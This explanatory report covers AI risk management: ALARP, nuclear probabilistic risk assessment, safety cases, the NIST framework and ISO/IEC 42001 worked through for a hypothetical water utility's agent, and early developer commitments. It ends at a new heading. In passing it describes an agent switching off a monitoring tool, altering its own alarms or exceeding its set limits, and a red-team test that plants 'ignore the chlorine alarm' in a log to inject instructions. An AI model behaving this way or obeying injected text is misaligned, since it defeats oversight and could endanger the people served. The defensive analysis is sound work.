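# Managing the dangers of AI: what developers and governments do to reduce the risks

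## Risk management before AI, and who owes what

AI risk management is the practice of working out how an AI system could cause harm, estimating how likely and severe that harm would be, and reducing it to a level that somebody has agreed to accept. Developers, the organisations that train AI models or build systems on them, do much of this work. Deployers, which use those systems in hospitals, banks or offices, do some of it. Governments, courts, standards bodies and independent testers advise, check or compel both. Most of the methods are older than AI. Engineers and regulators developed them in coal mines, nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms, and much of the effort to make AI safer has gone into finding out which of them work for AI.

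The dangers fall roughly into three kinds. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a criminal gang uses a model to find a weak point in a hospital's network and break in. Failure, or loss of control, means that the system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, might switch off a monitoring tool that slows it down. Wider social harm builds up across many ordinary uses, without a criminal or a malfunction. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give the example of biased outputs that deepen inequality. Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023), in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, told British policymakers that what is still a risk for one community may already be a harm for another.

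### Why the duty is shared

The duty to reduce these risks falls first on the developer, which knows the most about the model and controls its design. The developer chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse, and can delay or cancel its release. Outsiders see much less, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that external researchers lack access to model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

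However, a developer can understand a model's risks and control the model without having a motive to reduce those risks. When criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, and the developer pays little unless a court or regulator makes it pay more. Competition gives even managers who would prefer to wait a reason to hurry, because a developer that spends three more months on tests may lose customers to a rival that skips them. A rule that applies to every firm removes much of this disadvantage, so a cautious developer may want regulation requiring precautions that it would never adopt alone.

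Governments can impose such a rule, demand documents, levy fines and forbid sales, but they know less than the firms they oversee and often get their information from those firms. Janjeva and colleagues therefore say policymakers should gain visibility into AI development, as well as promote and enforce good practice. A regulator can hardly enforce a rule against conduct it cannot see. Firms will share some of the missing information only if governments make it safe to do so. Pataki observes in *How should government and business manage risks emerging from AI systems?* that firms will probably report near misses, events that almost caused harm, only when they expect no blame for them.

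Deployers also know things about the setting where an AI system is used that its developer doesn't. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant, for example, knows its patients and how many staff work the night shift.

### The general process and two meanings of risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the most general account of how an organisation should handle risk. *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, offers guidelines for any type of risk in any industry but imposes no requirements. In mid-2026, ISO had a committee draft of a third edition under review.

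Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model that can write and run computer code. Under ISO 31000, it starts by establishing the context. It identifies what it is assessing, who will use the model and who else the model could affect, and it writes down its risk criteria, including its risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept. Ziosi and colleagues stress the importance of this step because it determines which harms count and whom the developer consults. They also argue that for the most capable models, the developer must consider foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses.

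Next, the developer identifies risks by listing their sources, the events that could follow, the safeguards already in place and the possible consequences. One entry might be break-ins at hospitals. In the analysis step, the developer estimates how likely each event is and how bad it would be. In the evaluation step, it compares those estimates with the criteria from the first step. If a risk is too high, the developer treats it by adding a safeguard, restricting access or dropping the product. Monitoring follows, since ISO warns that a safeguard may not always have the effect its owner assumed. The developer may return to any earlier step because of what it learns after release. It consults and keeps records throughout.

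ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives, and the effect can be good or bad. A developer that followed this definition literally would count a late launch, a lawsuit or an unexpectedly popular product as a risk. It would count an injury to a stranger only if avoiding such injuries was one of its aims.

Safety engineers use a narrower definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, advises people who write product standards, and it defines risk as the combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, whoever suffers it. What counts as tolerable risk depends on society's current values, so a manufacturer cannot decide it from its own appetite for risk. The guide also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which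 is use the supplier did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. Because every product carries some residual risk even with all safeguards in place, the guide discourages the word "safe" and recommends, for example, "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Under ISO 31000, a company can treat a risk by insuring against it or by deciding to live with it. Ziosi and colleagues leave both options out of their account of AI safety because neither reduces the harm. Guide 51's definition, though, suits misuse and failure better than it suits wider social harm, since a biased hiring tool doesn't damage anyone's health or property in any obvious way.

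### How low is low enough

Neither document gives a number. British law has a rough answer, which dates from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal told employers to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Engineers call the resulting level of risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

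*ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), illustrates the test with two extremes. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. Between these extremes, the presumption favours safety. Under ALARP, an employer may have to adopt a measure that an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject for costing more than it saves, and the larger the risk, the larger the excess cost the employer must bear.

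Inspectors usually skip the arithmetic and ask whether the employer follows recognised good practice. Where a new technology has none, HSE expects the employer to follow existing practice as far as it applies and to weigh any further measures from first principles. HSE does not treat a strict standard as the legal minimum just because a few firms have adopted it. Until the regulator recognises that standard as good practice, a firm that adopted it voluntarily may return to a lower one. This matters for AI because many of the safeguards began as developers' own promises.

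The ALARP test applies to risks between an upper and a lower limit. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* rules out, in all but exceptional cases, any activity that exposes a worker to more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, or a member of the public to more than 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in a million, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and seldom asks for more. The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999–2000, for example, construction workers died at a rate of 1 in 21,438.

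HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE cautions against applying the limit even to a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so nobody should simply apply it to AI. But the process Britain used to set it does carry over. It involved a published estimate, a public debate and a decision by people accountable to voters.

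### Nuclear power and the safety case

A limit of 1 in 5,000 a year is useful only if someone can estimate how often a disaster that has never happened will occur. Nuclear engineers developed a method for this called probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* sets out the steps. Analysts pick the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each occurs. They then use an event tree to trace the plant's response, with a branch at each point where a safety system could work or fail. For one of those systems, they use a fault tree to work back from its failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that would cause it.

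If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling fails in 1 of every 100 breaks, that sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years. Analysts multiply in this way for each sequence of failures, then add the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome. They take special care over any single fault that could disable several systems together, because it would make the multiplied figure far too low. A full study has three levels: how often the core suffers damage, how much radioactive material escapes, and how the release affects people and the economy. The uncertainty grows at each level. The NRC reports a range of outcomes rather than a single number.

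The first full-scope study of this kind was WASH-1400, which the NRC dates to October 1975. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania combined equipment failures with human mistakes. Touzet and colleagues describe it as the sort of cascade that older methods had struggled to predict and the new method was well suited to, and regulators relied on the new method more heavily afterwards. It never replaced the older methods, and regulators still require proof that a reactor can survive a fixed list of severe accidents, however unlikely, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, goes further. It does not certify a hull on the basis of a probability, because nobody can verify one, and requires measurements and test results instead.

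A safety case brings such evidence together in one argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator has to write and defend it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They came to the North Sea after the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire on 6 July 1988 and 167 people died. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was to make every operator submit a safety case to the regulator (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

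HSE later evaluated the offshore regulations and reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. The finding deserves some weight, but less than it first appears to, because HSE was judging its own rules, though with support from independent research. It also acknowledged that the industry had made changes of its own after the fire. Critics see a weakness in safety cases themselves. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that people who set out to prove a system safe notice the evidence that agrees with them, and that they should try to prove it unsafe instead. At worst, the result is a document that approves a decision already taken, which people in the field call "paper safety".

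AI researchers and developers began using safety cases in about 2024, but Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older field, think they adopted only part of the method. In engineering, developers build the safety case alongside the system, from first design to retirement, and use it to guide their decisions. AI developers tend to present the case at release and base it on tests that found no dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is fit to fly because of thousands of decisions made during its design, and that a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence.

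### A worked example

The same arithmetic applies to the developer with the code-writing model. The figures that follow are invented. The developer expects criminals to make 400 attempts a year to use the model against hospitals. Three barriers stand in the way. The model's training to refuse such requests fails in 10% of attempts. The developer's account monitoring misses half of those, and the hospital's own defences fail against 5% of what remains:

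400 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 1 successful attack a year

If an attack does $2 million of harm on average, the expected harm is $2 million a year. The developer has stated a tolerance of $500,000, so it cannot release the model as it stands. It adds a filter that checks the model's answers and misses one harmful answer in ten. This lowers the expected harm to $200,000 a year, a residual risk within the tolerance.

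Now suppose that the guess about attempts was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Case | Attempts a year | Successful attacks a year | Expected harm a year | Within $500,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 400 | 1 | $2 million | No |
| Filter added | 400 | 0.1 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Filter added, ten times the attempts | 4,000 | 1 | $2 million | No |
| No filter, a tenth of the attempts | 40 | 0.1 | $200,000 | Yes |

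The filter is not enough if there are 4,000 attempts, and it is unnecessary if there are only 40. Nobody has a good way to choose between these figures before release, so an honest assessor would report the range and the input it mostly depends on. A developer that wanted to go ahead with the release could pick the low figure without lying, which is one reason to have an outsider check the inputs.

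Under ALARP, the developer could not stop at its tolerance either. A second filter might cost $150,000 a year and halve the remaining $200,000 of harm. It would cost more than the $100,000 it saves, so it would fail a plain cost-benefit test. Under the British rule, the developer might well have to buy it anyway, because the cost is hardly out of all proportion to the benefit. An expected harm of $200,000 a year could also mean either frequent small losses or one ruinous event every few centuries. HSE has a separate limit for accidents with 50 deaths because societies do not treat the two alike.

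### Where AI strains the method

Nuclear analysts can look up how often pumps fail, but few such records exist for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who complained that incident reports seldom describe the tools or abilities involved and that developers publicise successes more readily than failures. Estimating how much AI adds to an attacker's chances also requires knowing how attackers fare without it, which is getting harder to measure because fewer of them now work without it. Analysts fall back on expert judgement, but experts also struggle without data to calibrate their estimates against. The tests that developers run most often measure what a model can do, which is only one input to the estimate of harm.

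Unlike cooling pipes, attackers also learn. A criminal whose request the model refuses will rephrase it. In the example, the refusal training fails in 10% of attempts. If each attacker makes ten independent tries, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so a safeguard that stops 90% of single attempts stops only about 35% of these attackers.

Multiplying the barriers' failure rates together also assumes that the filter still misses 10% of the requests that have already got past the refusal training. A cleverly disguised request may well get past both. If the filter misses half of those requests, expected harm rises from $200,000 to $1 million and the verdict changes again. Jackson and colleagues find that most current models of AI risk are built on the assumption that inputs are independent, seldom with good reason. Checking for independence is laborious because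 any pair of inputs might be linked, and the number of pairs grows from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten.

Accidents that nobody has thought to list are the hardest problem for probabilistic risk assessment, which requires analysts to name the ways a system might fail. A failure they haven't imagined adds nothing to the calculated risk. Engineers assemble a reactor from parts whose behaviour they understand, but developers fit an AI model's internal structure to data and have no blueprint from which to predict what it will do. The same model may draft letters, write software and run errands online, and its successor may do things that it could not.

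Nuclear regulators can combine probability estimates with proof that a plant would survive its worst listed accidents. AI developers so far have only weak versions of both, so Touzet and colleagues want research into AI systems that could be proven safe. Estimating the probabilities is still useful, because writing out the steps of an attack shows which assumption most affects the result and where another safeguard would help most. Researchers have begun to publish numerical models of AI-assisted attacks on that basis.

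### The instruments

Touzet and colleagues sketch one way to divide the work, in which developers model the risks of their own systems, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance fixed beforehand. They leave the level of that tolerance to policymakers and democratic debate. The scheme gives each party a task suited to its knowledge and authority, but it requires a regulator with the power to demand the figures and a public decision about how much risk is too much. In practice, governments and companies have used a looser set of instruments, which differ most in whether they are binding. For instance, standards bodies began publishing AI-specific risk management standards in 2023, but a company can ignore them unless a law or a customer requires them.

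| Instrument | Who acts | What it does | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards bodies write them; developers and deployers adopt them | Describe agreed practice | No, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Voluntary commitments | Developers | Promise safeguards or limits in public | No; the developer can usually revise them |
| Testing | Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators | Looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Only where a law or contract requires it |
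| Disclosure law | Legislators pass it; developers publish; regulators enforce | Brings safety plans and incidents into the open | Yes, as to what a developer must publish; it need not set a level of safety |
| Third-party audit | Outside auditors | Checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria | Only where a law or contract requires it |
| Approval before release | A regulator | Permits or blocks a system before anyone can use it | Yes |
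| Liability | Injured people sue; courts decide | Makes those responsible pay for harm | Yes, but only after the harm |

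## 2023: standards bodies write risk management for AI

In 2023, standards bodies turned general risk management into guidance for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January. ISO and its partner for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 23894 in February and ISO/IEC 42001 in December. All three are voluntary, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) finds that US agencies and government purchasers increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline, so a firm that ignores it may lose a contract.

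An imaginary water utility serves 80,000 people. Only one operator works at night, and the utility wants an AI agent to watch the sensors, schedule the pumps and set the chlorine dose. Too little chlorine lets bacteria survive, and too much can make people ill. The agent runs on a general-purpose model that the utility rents from a developer, which makes the utility a deployer.

### The NIST framework

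Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, development took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as independent of any sector or use, so the same text has to serve a bank, a waterworks and a developer of frontier models.

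The *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, begins with seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system.

| Characteristic | Meaning | For the water agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Does its intended job, and goes on doing it | Sets the right dose in January and in July |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Keeps badly dosed water out of the mains |
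| Secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and surprises, or degrades safely | Copes when an intruder tampers with a sensor |
| Accountable and transparent | People can find out what happened and who decided it | Keeps a log of each change and who approved it |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what it means | Lets the operator see why the dose went up |
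| Privacy-enhanced | Protects personal information and people's control over it | Does not reveal from meter readings which homes are empty |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Keeps systemic, statistical and human bias in check | Does not always cut pressure in the same poor district |

These characteristics can conflict. The utility might choose a simple dosing rule that any operator can follow, but lose some accuracy on hot days when demand jumps. NIST acknowledges that analysis can identify such a trade-off without resolving it, because the right choice depends on what the people involved value. It asks only that they make the choice openly and justify it.

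### From four functions to a list of tasks

The practical part of the framework, the Core, has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the system's setting and possible effects, Measure covers the tests, and Manage covers the decisions that follow. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unofficial guide.

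A subcategory describes a result and leaves the method open. Under Govern 1.6, for example, an organisation should have a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems. To turn this into a task, the utility must assign a person, set a deadline and specify a record. It might give its IT manager until March to list every AI system on the premises, and the manager might find a forecasting tool in the billing office that nobody in operations knew about. The finished list is the evidence that the utility has achieved the result.

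NIST publishes a companion Playbook, also voluntary, that suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says that the actions are not a checklist and that an organisation may choose the subcategories that suit it. Most users would set up Govern first, go on to Map, and then move between the functions as they learn more.

Under **Govern**, the utility's board makes the operations director accountable for the agent and lists the drinking-water laws that apply. It writes down who may switch the agent off and trains the night operators to do it. The framework also calls for a contingency plan in case a supplier's high-risk system fails, so the utility plans for the old timer-based controller to take over within five minutes if the developer's service goes down. The utility also writes down how it would retire the agent.

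**Map.** The utility records what the agent is for and what it must never do, such as open the valves to the emergency reservoir. It also records the limits of the agent's knowledge. If the agent has worked only with river water and the utility switches to boreholes in a drought, the file should state that nobody knows how well the agent doses borehole water. The utility then estimates how likely and how severe each effect on the public would be, using its own experience, public incident reports and the views of outsiders. It also sets its risk tolerance, for instance no more than one unsafe dose in the mains every ten years. By the end of Map, the utility should know enough to decide whether to pursue the project.

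**Measure.** One subcategory, Measure 2.6, calls for a demonstration that the residual risk is within the tolerance and that the system can fail safely. Tests alone may not get the utility there. Suppose the agent completes 300 simulated nights and never orders an unsafe dose. If its true failure rate were 1% a night, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a clean run:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The utility can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1% a night, which could still mean three or four unsafe orders a year. To show that the rate is below one in ten years (1 in 3,650 nights), the utility would need almost 11,000 simulated nights without an unsafe order, and the simulation would have to closely resemble real nights.

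A second barrier is cheaper. The utility could install an electrical limiter that blocks any dose outside a safe band, whatever the agent orders. If the limiter fails once in 1,000 demands, then even at the 1% rate an unsafe dose gets through on this fraction of nights:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is once in about 270 years, well within the tolerance. But if the agent and the limiter read the same chlorine sensor, one broken sensor makes both fail, so the limiter needs its own sensor.

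NIST also wants people who did not build the system to help assess it regularly, and wants a record of the risks that nobody can measure. One such risk at the waterworks is how a tired operator will respond to the fiftieth false alarm of the night.

**Manage.** The director now decides whether to go ahead. Under the framework, she must also consider non-AI alternatives, so she compares the agent with the timer it would replace. For each serious risk she has the same choices as under ISO 31000, including insuring against it or accepting it. She lets the agent run the pumps and adjust chlorine within the limiter's band, and requires the operator's approval for anything outside it. She also records the residual risk for the people who will use the agent, tests the off switch and sets a date for the next review.

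The framework gives the director an order of work she can justify, and she would probably have missed the borehole problem without it. But NIST supplied none of the numbers, and a less careful utility could write just one sentence under each of the same headings.

### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. On 26 July 2024, NIST released its Generative AI Profile, which covers models that produce text, images, code and similar material. It lists twelve risks that these models create or make worse. Five concern what a model might produce: information that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or degrading content; harmful bias; and confabulation, or false statements presented as fact. The other seven are data privacy, environmental impacts, information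 integrity, information security, intellectual property, how work is arranged between people and AI, and the value chain, meaning the parts and data from other firms.

Dhiman counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile, each linked to one of the four functions. One security action is red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weak points. The utility's testers might plant an instruction in a maintenance log, such as "ignore the chlorine alarm", and see whether the agent follows it. This attack is called prompt injection, and an agent is vulnerable to it whenever it reads text that a stranger could have written.

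About four of the twelve risks matter much to the utility. The agent might confabulate a reading from a dead sensor, an intruder might inject instructions, the operator might trust the agent too much, or the rented model might contain a fault introduced elsewhere. The utility can do little about weapons information, which is the developer's responsibility. The danger that most concerns a waterworks, an agent taking an action nobody authorised, is not among the twelve headings. The list reflects how most people used generative AI in mid-2024, which was to produce content.

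### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 23894 keeps the steps of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and adds guidance about AI at each one. An annex lists common sources of risk, including the degree of automation and the difficulty of explaining a model's output. A utility that already uses ISO 31000 for burst pipes and floods can add an AI agent to the same risk register, rate its risks on the same scales and review them at the same monthly meeting. The utility cannot be certified for doing so, because ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance.

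ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check. It is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes. Many firms already knew its structure from ISO's long-standing standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The structure follows a cycle called plan, do, check, act. To plan, the utility decides which systems and sites are in scope, adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks and selects safeguards. It then operates the agent under those safeguards. It checks the arrangement by monitoring the results, auditing itself and reporting to senior managers. It then acts on what it finds and begins the cycle again.

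An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a specific measure, such as keeping event logs or assigning responsibilities between a firm and its suppliers. The utility compares its own safeguards with the 38 controls and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining which ones it uses and why it leaves any out. It could reasonably leave out some of the controls on training data because it doesn't train its own model, but an auditor would not accept that reason from the developer.

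The standard also requires an AI system impact assessment, which Dhiman says applies when a system could have a high impact on individuals, groups or society. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to do one. In an ordinary risk assessment under ISO 31000, which considers risks to the organisation's own objectives, the utility might list a fine and bad publicity as the consequences of a chlorine spike. In the impact assessment, it has to consider the people who drink the water. It might discover that a dialysis clinic relies on filters to remove chlorine before the water reaches patients' blood, and that a spike too small to affect anyone else could overwhelm those filters. The utility might then agree to phone the clinic whenever the dose rises.

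Certification is optional. An accredited company usually carries out the first audit in two stages. In the first stage, auditors read the policy, the risk and impact assessments and the statement of applicability. In the second, they visit, interview staff and sample the records. They might ask for the April test report, follow one alarm from the log to the repair, and ask the night operator to show how to switch the agent off. If the operator does not know, the auditors record a nonconformity, which the utility has to correct. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. The auditors do not have to test the chlorine or the model in any of these audits.

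### What the utility does and what the developer does

The NIST functions and the ISO requirements overlap enough that the utility can keep one set of records for both.

| NIST function | Closest ISO/IEC 42001 requirement | Utility's part | Model developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Clause 5 on leadership; controls on policies, roles and suppliers | Makes a director answerable; writes the contract | Gives notice of model changes; names a contact for emergencies |
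| Map | Clause 4 on context; Clause 6 on risk and impact assessment | Describes the waterworks and the people who depend on it | Discloses the model's intended uses and known limits |
| Measure | Clause 9 on performance evaluation; controls on testing and monitoring | Tests the agent with its own pumps and sensors | Tests the model for dangerous abilities and resistance to manipulation |
| Manage | Clause 8 on operation; Clause 10 on improvement | Approves, limits or switches off the agent | Repairs faults in the model and warns customers |

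The match is approximate, and Dhiman warns that these tables, which consultants call crosswalks, make the documents look interchangeable when they are not. NIST offers advice on managing a risk, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation. A utility could follow NIST's advice closely and still fail an ISO audit because its managers never held the required review.

The utility is weakest in the last column, because it cannot inspect the model and can hardly force a large developer to answer questions. If the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the 300 simulated nights are evidence only about the old one. The framework includes policies for suppliers' software and a map of the risks in every component, but the utility gets the information it needs for these only if its contract or the law requires the developer to give notice of changes.

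*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two ways to divide this authority. A developer's knowledge of its model justifies giving the developer control over dangerous abilities and release. But the developer doesn't know the local rules, the contracts or the consequences of a particular action, and it doesn't bear most of those consequences. Wang calls the danger "authority without consequence" and would give the final decision on each high-impact action to the organisation that answers for it. Of the public frameworks compared, NIST's is among those that favour the deployer most.

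Wang's argument is persuasive for the chlorine dose, because the director knows about the dialysis clinic and the developer does not. However, it depends on the deployer having enough staff to use its authority, and a utility with one night operator may not. Wang's paper also promotes a particular design for recording approvals, which a small utility would have to buy and maintain. The division of work remained unsettled in late 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified.

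### Colorado's legal defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, gave these voluntary documents some legal force. The Act dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. As Dhiman recounts, it recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even when the accusation is true. To use this defence, a firm had to follow a framework and also find the violation, for instance through testing or an internal review, and correct it.

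The defence gave firms a reason to adopt a framework without requiring them to, and it rewarded those that looked for their own mistakes. One weakness was that a court would have had to decide what "following" the NIST framework means, because NIST lets each user choose among the subcategories. An ISO certificate would have been easier to show a judge, though it proves less about the decision that harmed someone.

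Colorado repealed the Act in 2026 and replaced it with another law, so firms can no longer rely on the 2024 defence. This shows the risk of building a compliance programme around one state's incentive, since a firm that had adopted the NIST framework only for the defence lost its main reason to continue. The repeal did not affect the utility, because its agent makes no decisions about jobs or loans.

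### Revision and new guidance, 2025 to 2026

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The most obvious candidate for removal in version 1.0 is a Govern category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. That category also includes deciding who oversees an AI system, a task the utility would want to keep under another heading.

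The 2023 text remains the only finished version of the framework, although several websites have since wrongly described a finished "AI RMF 2.0". NIST still listed version 1.0 as under revision in mid-2026, and on 9 December 2026 it released a draft for public comment titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST adopted after an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed it to. NIST now applies the term to AI in general, so the new title does not limit the framework to systems more capable than people. The illustration that NIST (2026) published with the draft still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

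On 7 April 2026, NIST also released a plan for a profile on critical infrastructure, which is closer to the utility's needs. The profile will cover energy, water and transport, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) say such operators need predictable behaviour, explanations, and equipment that fails safely or loses performance gradually. They acknowledge that many operators have old machinery, scattered sites and limited resources. Their examples include an AI system that alerts human supervisors as its performance declines, and plant monitors that would have caught the switch to borehole water because they detect when conditions move outside the verified range.

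The profile would also help operators turn their needs into requirements that a developer can act on. The utility might ask for a model that stops and calls the operator when two sensors disagree, rather than one that is "trustworthy". Sharing a set of requirements would give small utilities more bargaining power. But the document only sets out a plan and invites readers to join a mailing list, so a director who has to decide this year cannot use it.

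NIST has published no AI RMF profile for agents, though Dhiman notes that community groups have proposed one. Two of NIST's cybersecurity projects do deal with agents. The first, a preliminary draft called the Cyber AI Profile, builds on NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reads it as extending to fully agentic systems. In the second, the firm reports, NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI.

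The other appeared in October 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is joint guidance from NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency). It contains ten voluntary practices, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It covers control incidents, a danger that had no heading in the Generative AI Profile. It defines these as incidents in which an agent, without instruction from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits set for it.

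The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they add that the practices may also apply to deployers. Several of the practices would improve the utility's file. The utility should protect the monitoring system as well as the agent, because an agent that can alter its own alarms is effectively unsupervised. If the agent does something unexpected, the utility should preserve the evidence, shut the activity down, and verify the containment before restarting the agent. Under the 2023 framework the utility already needed a way to deactivate the agent, and the conditions for restarting it are a useful addition.

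### Three criticisms

Critics object that the standards set no level of acceptable risk. NIST acknowledges that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". A second utility could copy the first one's file, change the tolerance from one unsafe dose in ten years to one a year, and still conform. The usual reply is that no single figure could suit both a waterworks and a music recommender, and that limits should come from laws and from regulators who know the field. Dhiman similarly notes that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves context, contracts or the law to define unacceptable risk.

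The reply works for water, because drinking-water rules limit chlorine whether a person or an agent sets the dose, but it works much less well for a frontier model. In 2023 no regulator had decided how much a model could be allowed to raise a criminal's chances of breaking into a hospital, so a developer that followed the NIST framework chose its own limit and measured itself against it.

A second complaint is that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a process, not the safety of a product. The utility could have held a valid certificate on the night its agent poisoned the supply. In the European Union, a certificate holder must still meet the legal requirements for each particular system, and the law provides harmonised standards for doing so. Defenders can answer that a certificate for one version of an agent would be out of date at the next model update, whereas a good process requires the utility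 to test again. They have a point, and auditors make the town safer when they find that the night operator cannot use the off switch. But the process can only catch problems that the organisation is willing and able to look for. A buyer should treat the certificate as evidence that someone assessed the risks and keeps records, and ask separately for the test results.

The third objection is that NIST and ISO wrote for organisations in general. A small utility has to work out what 72 subcategories mean for its pumps and valves, and may have to assign its one spare engineer to the paperwork. NIST's profiles do this work once for a whole sector, but the only finished AI RMF profile that concerns the utility's model dates from 2024 and concentrates on generated content. The infrastructure profile is still a concept. Dhiman sees a widening gap between the standards and both general-purpose and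 agentic AI.

The generality of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 matters even more for frontier developers, whose products can create risks that customers can't control. The director of a waterworks can judge from her own pumps what would count as a disaster, but a frontier developer has to decide which abilities would be too dangerous to release to millions of strangers. Neither document names any ability that should stop a release.

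## 2023 to early 2026: developers set their own safety thresholds

Frontier developers began to name such abilities themselves in the second half of 2023, after first making looser promises. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Eight promises at the White House

Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models. The testers would check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, showed bias, or could copy itself. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, reward outsiders who reported flaws, publish each major model's capabilities and limits, and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio. They would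 share information about risks, study social harms such as discrimination, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. A larger gap, which Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, is that the text does not connect red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. A company could have learned that its model helped with weapons, reported this and released the model anyway without breaking its word. Ee and O'Brien also found nothing on when a company should publish its weights for anyone to download, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the others. The companies set no penalties, and they meant the promises to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

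### How a frontier safety framework works

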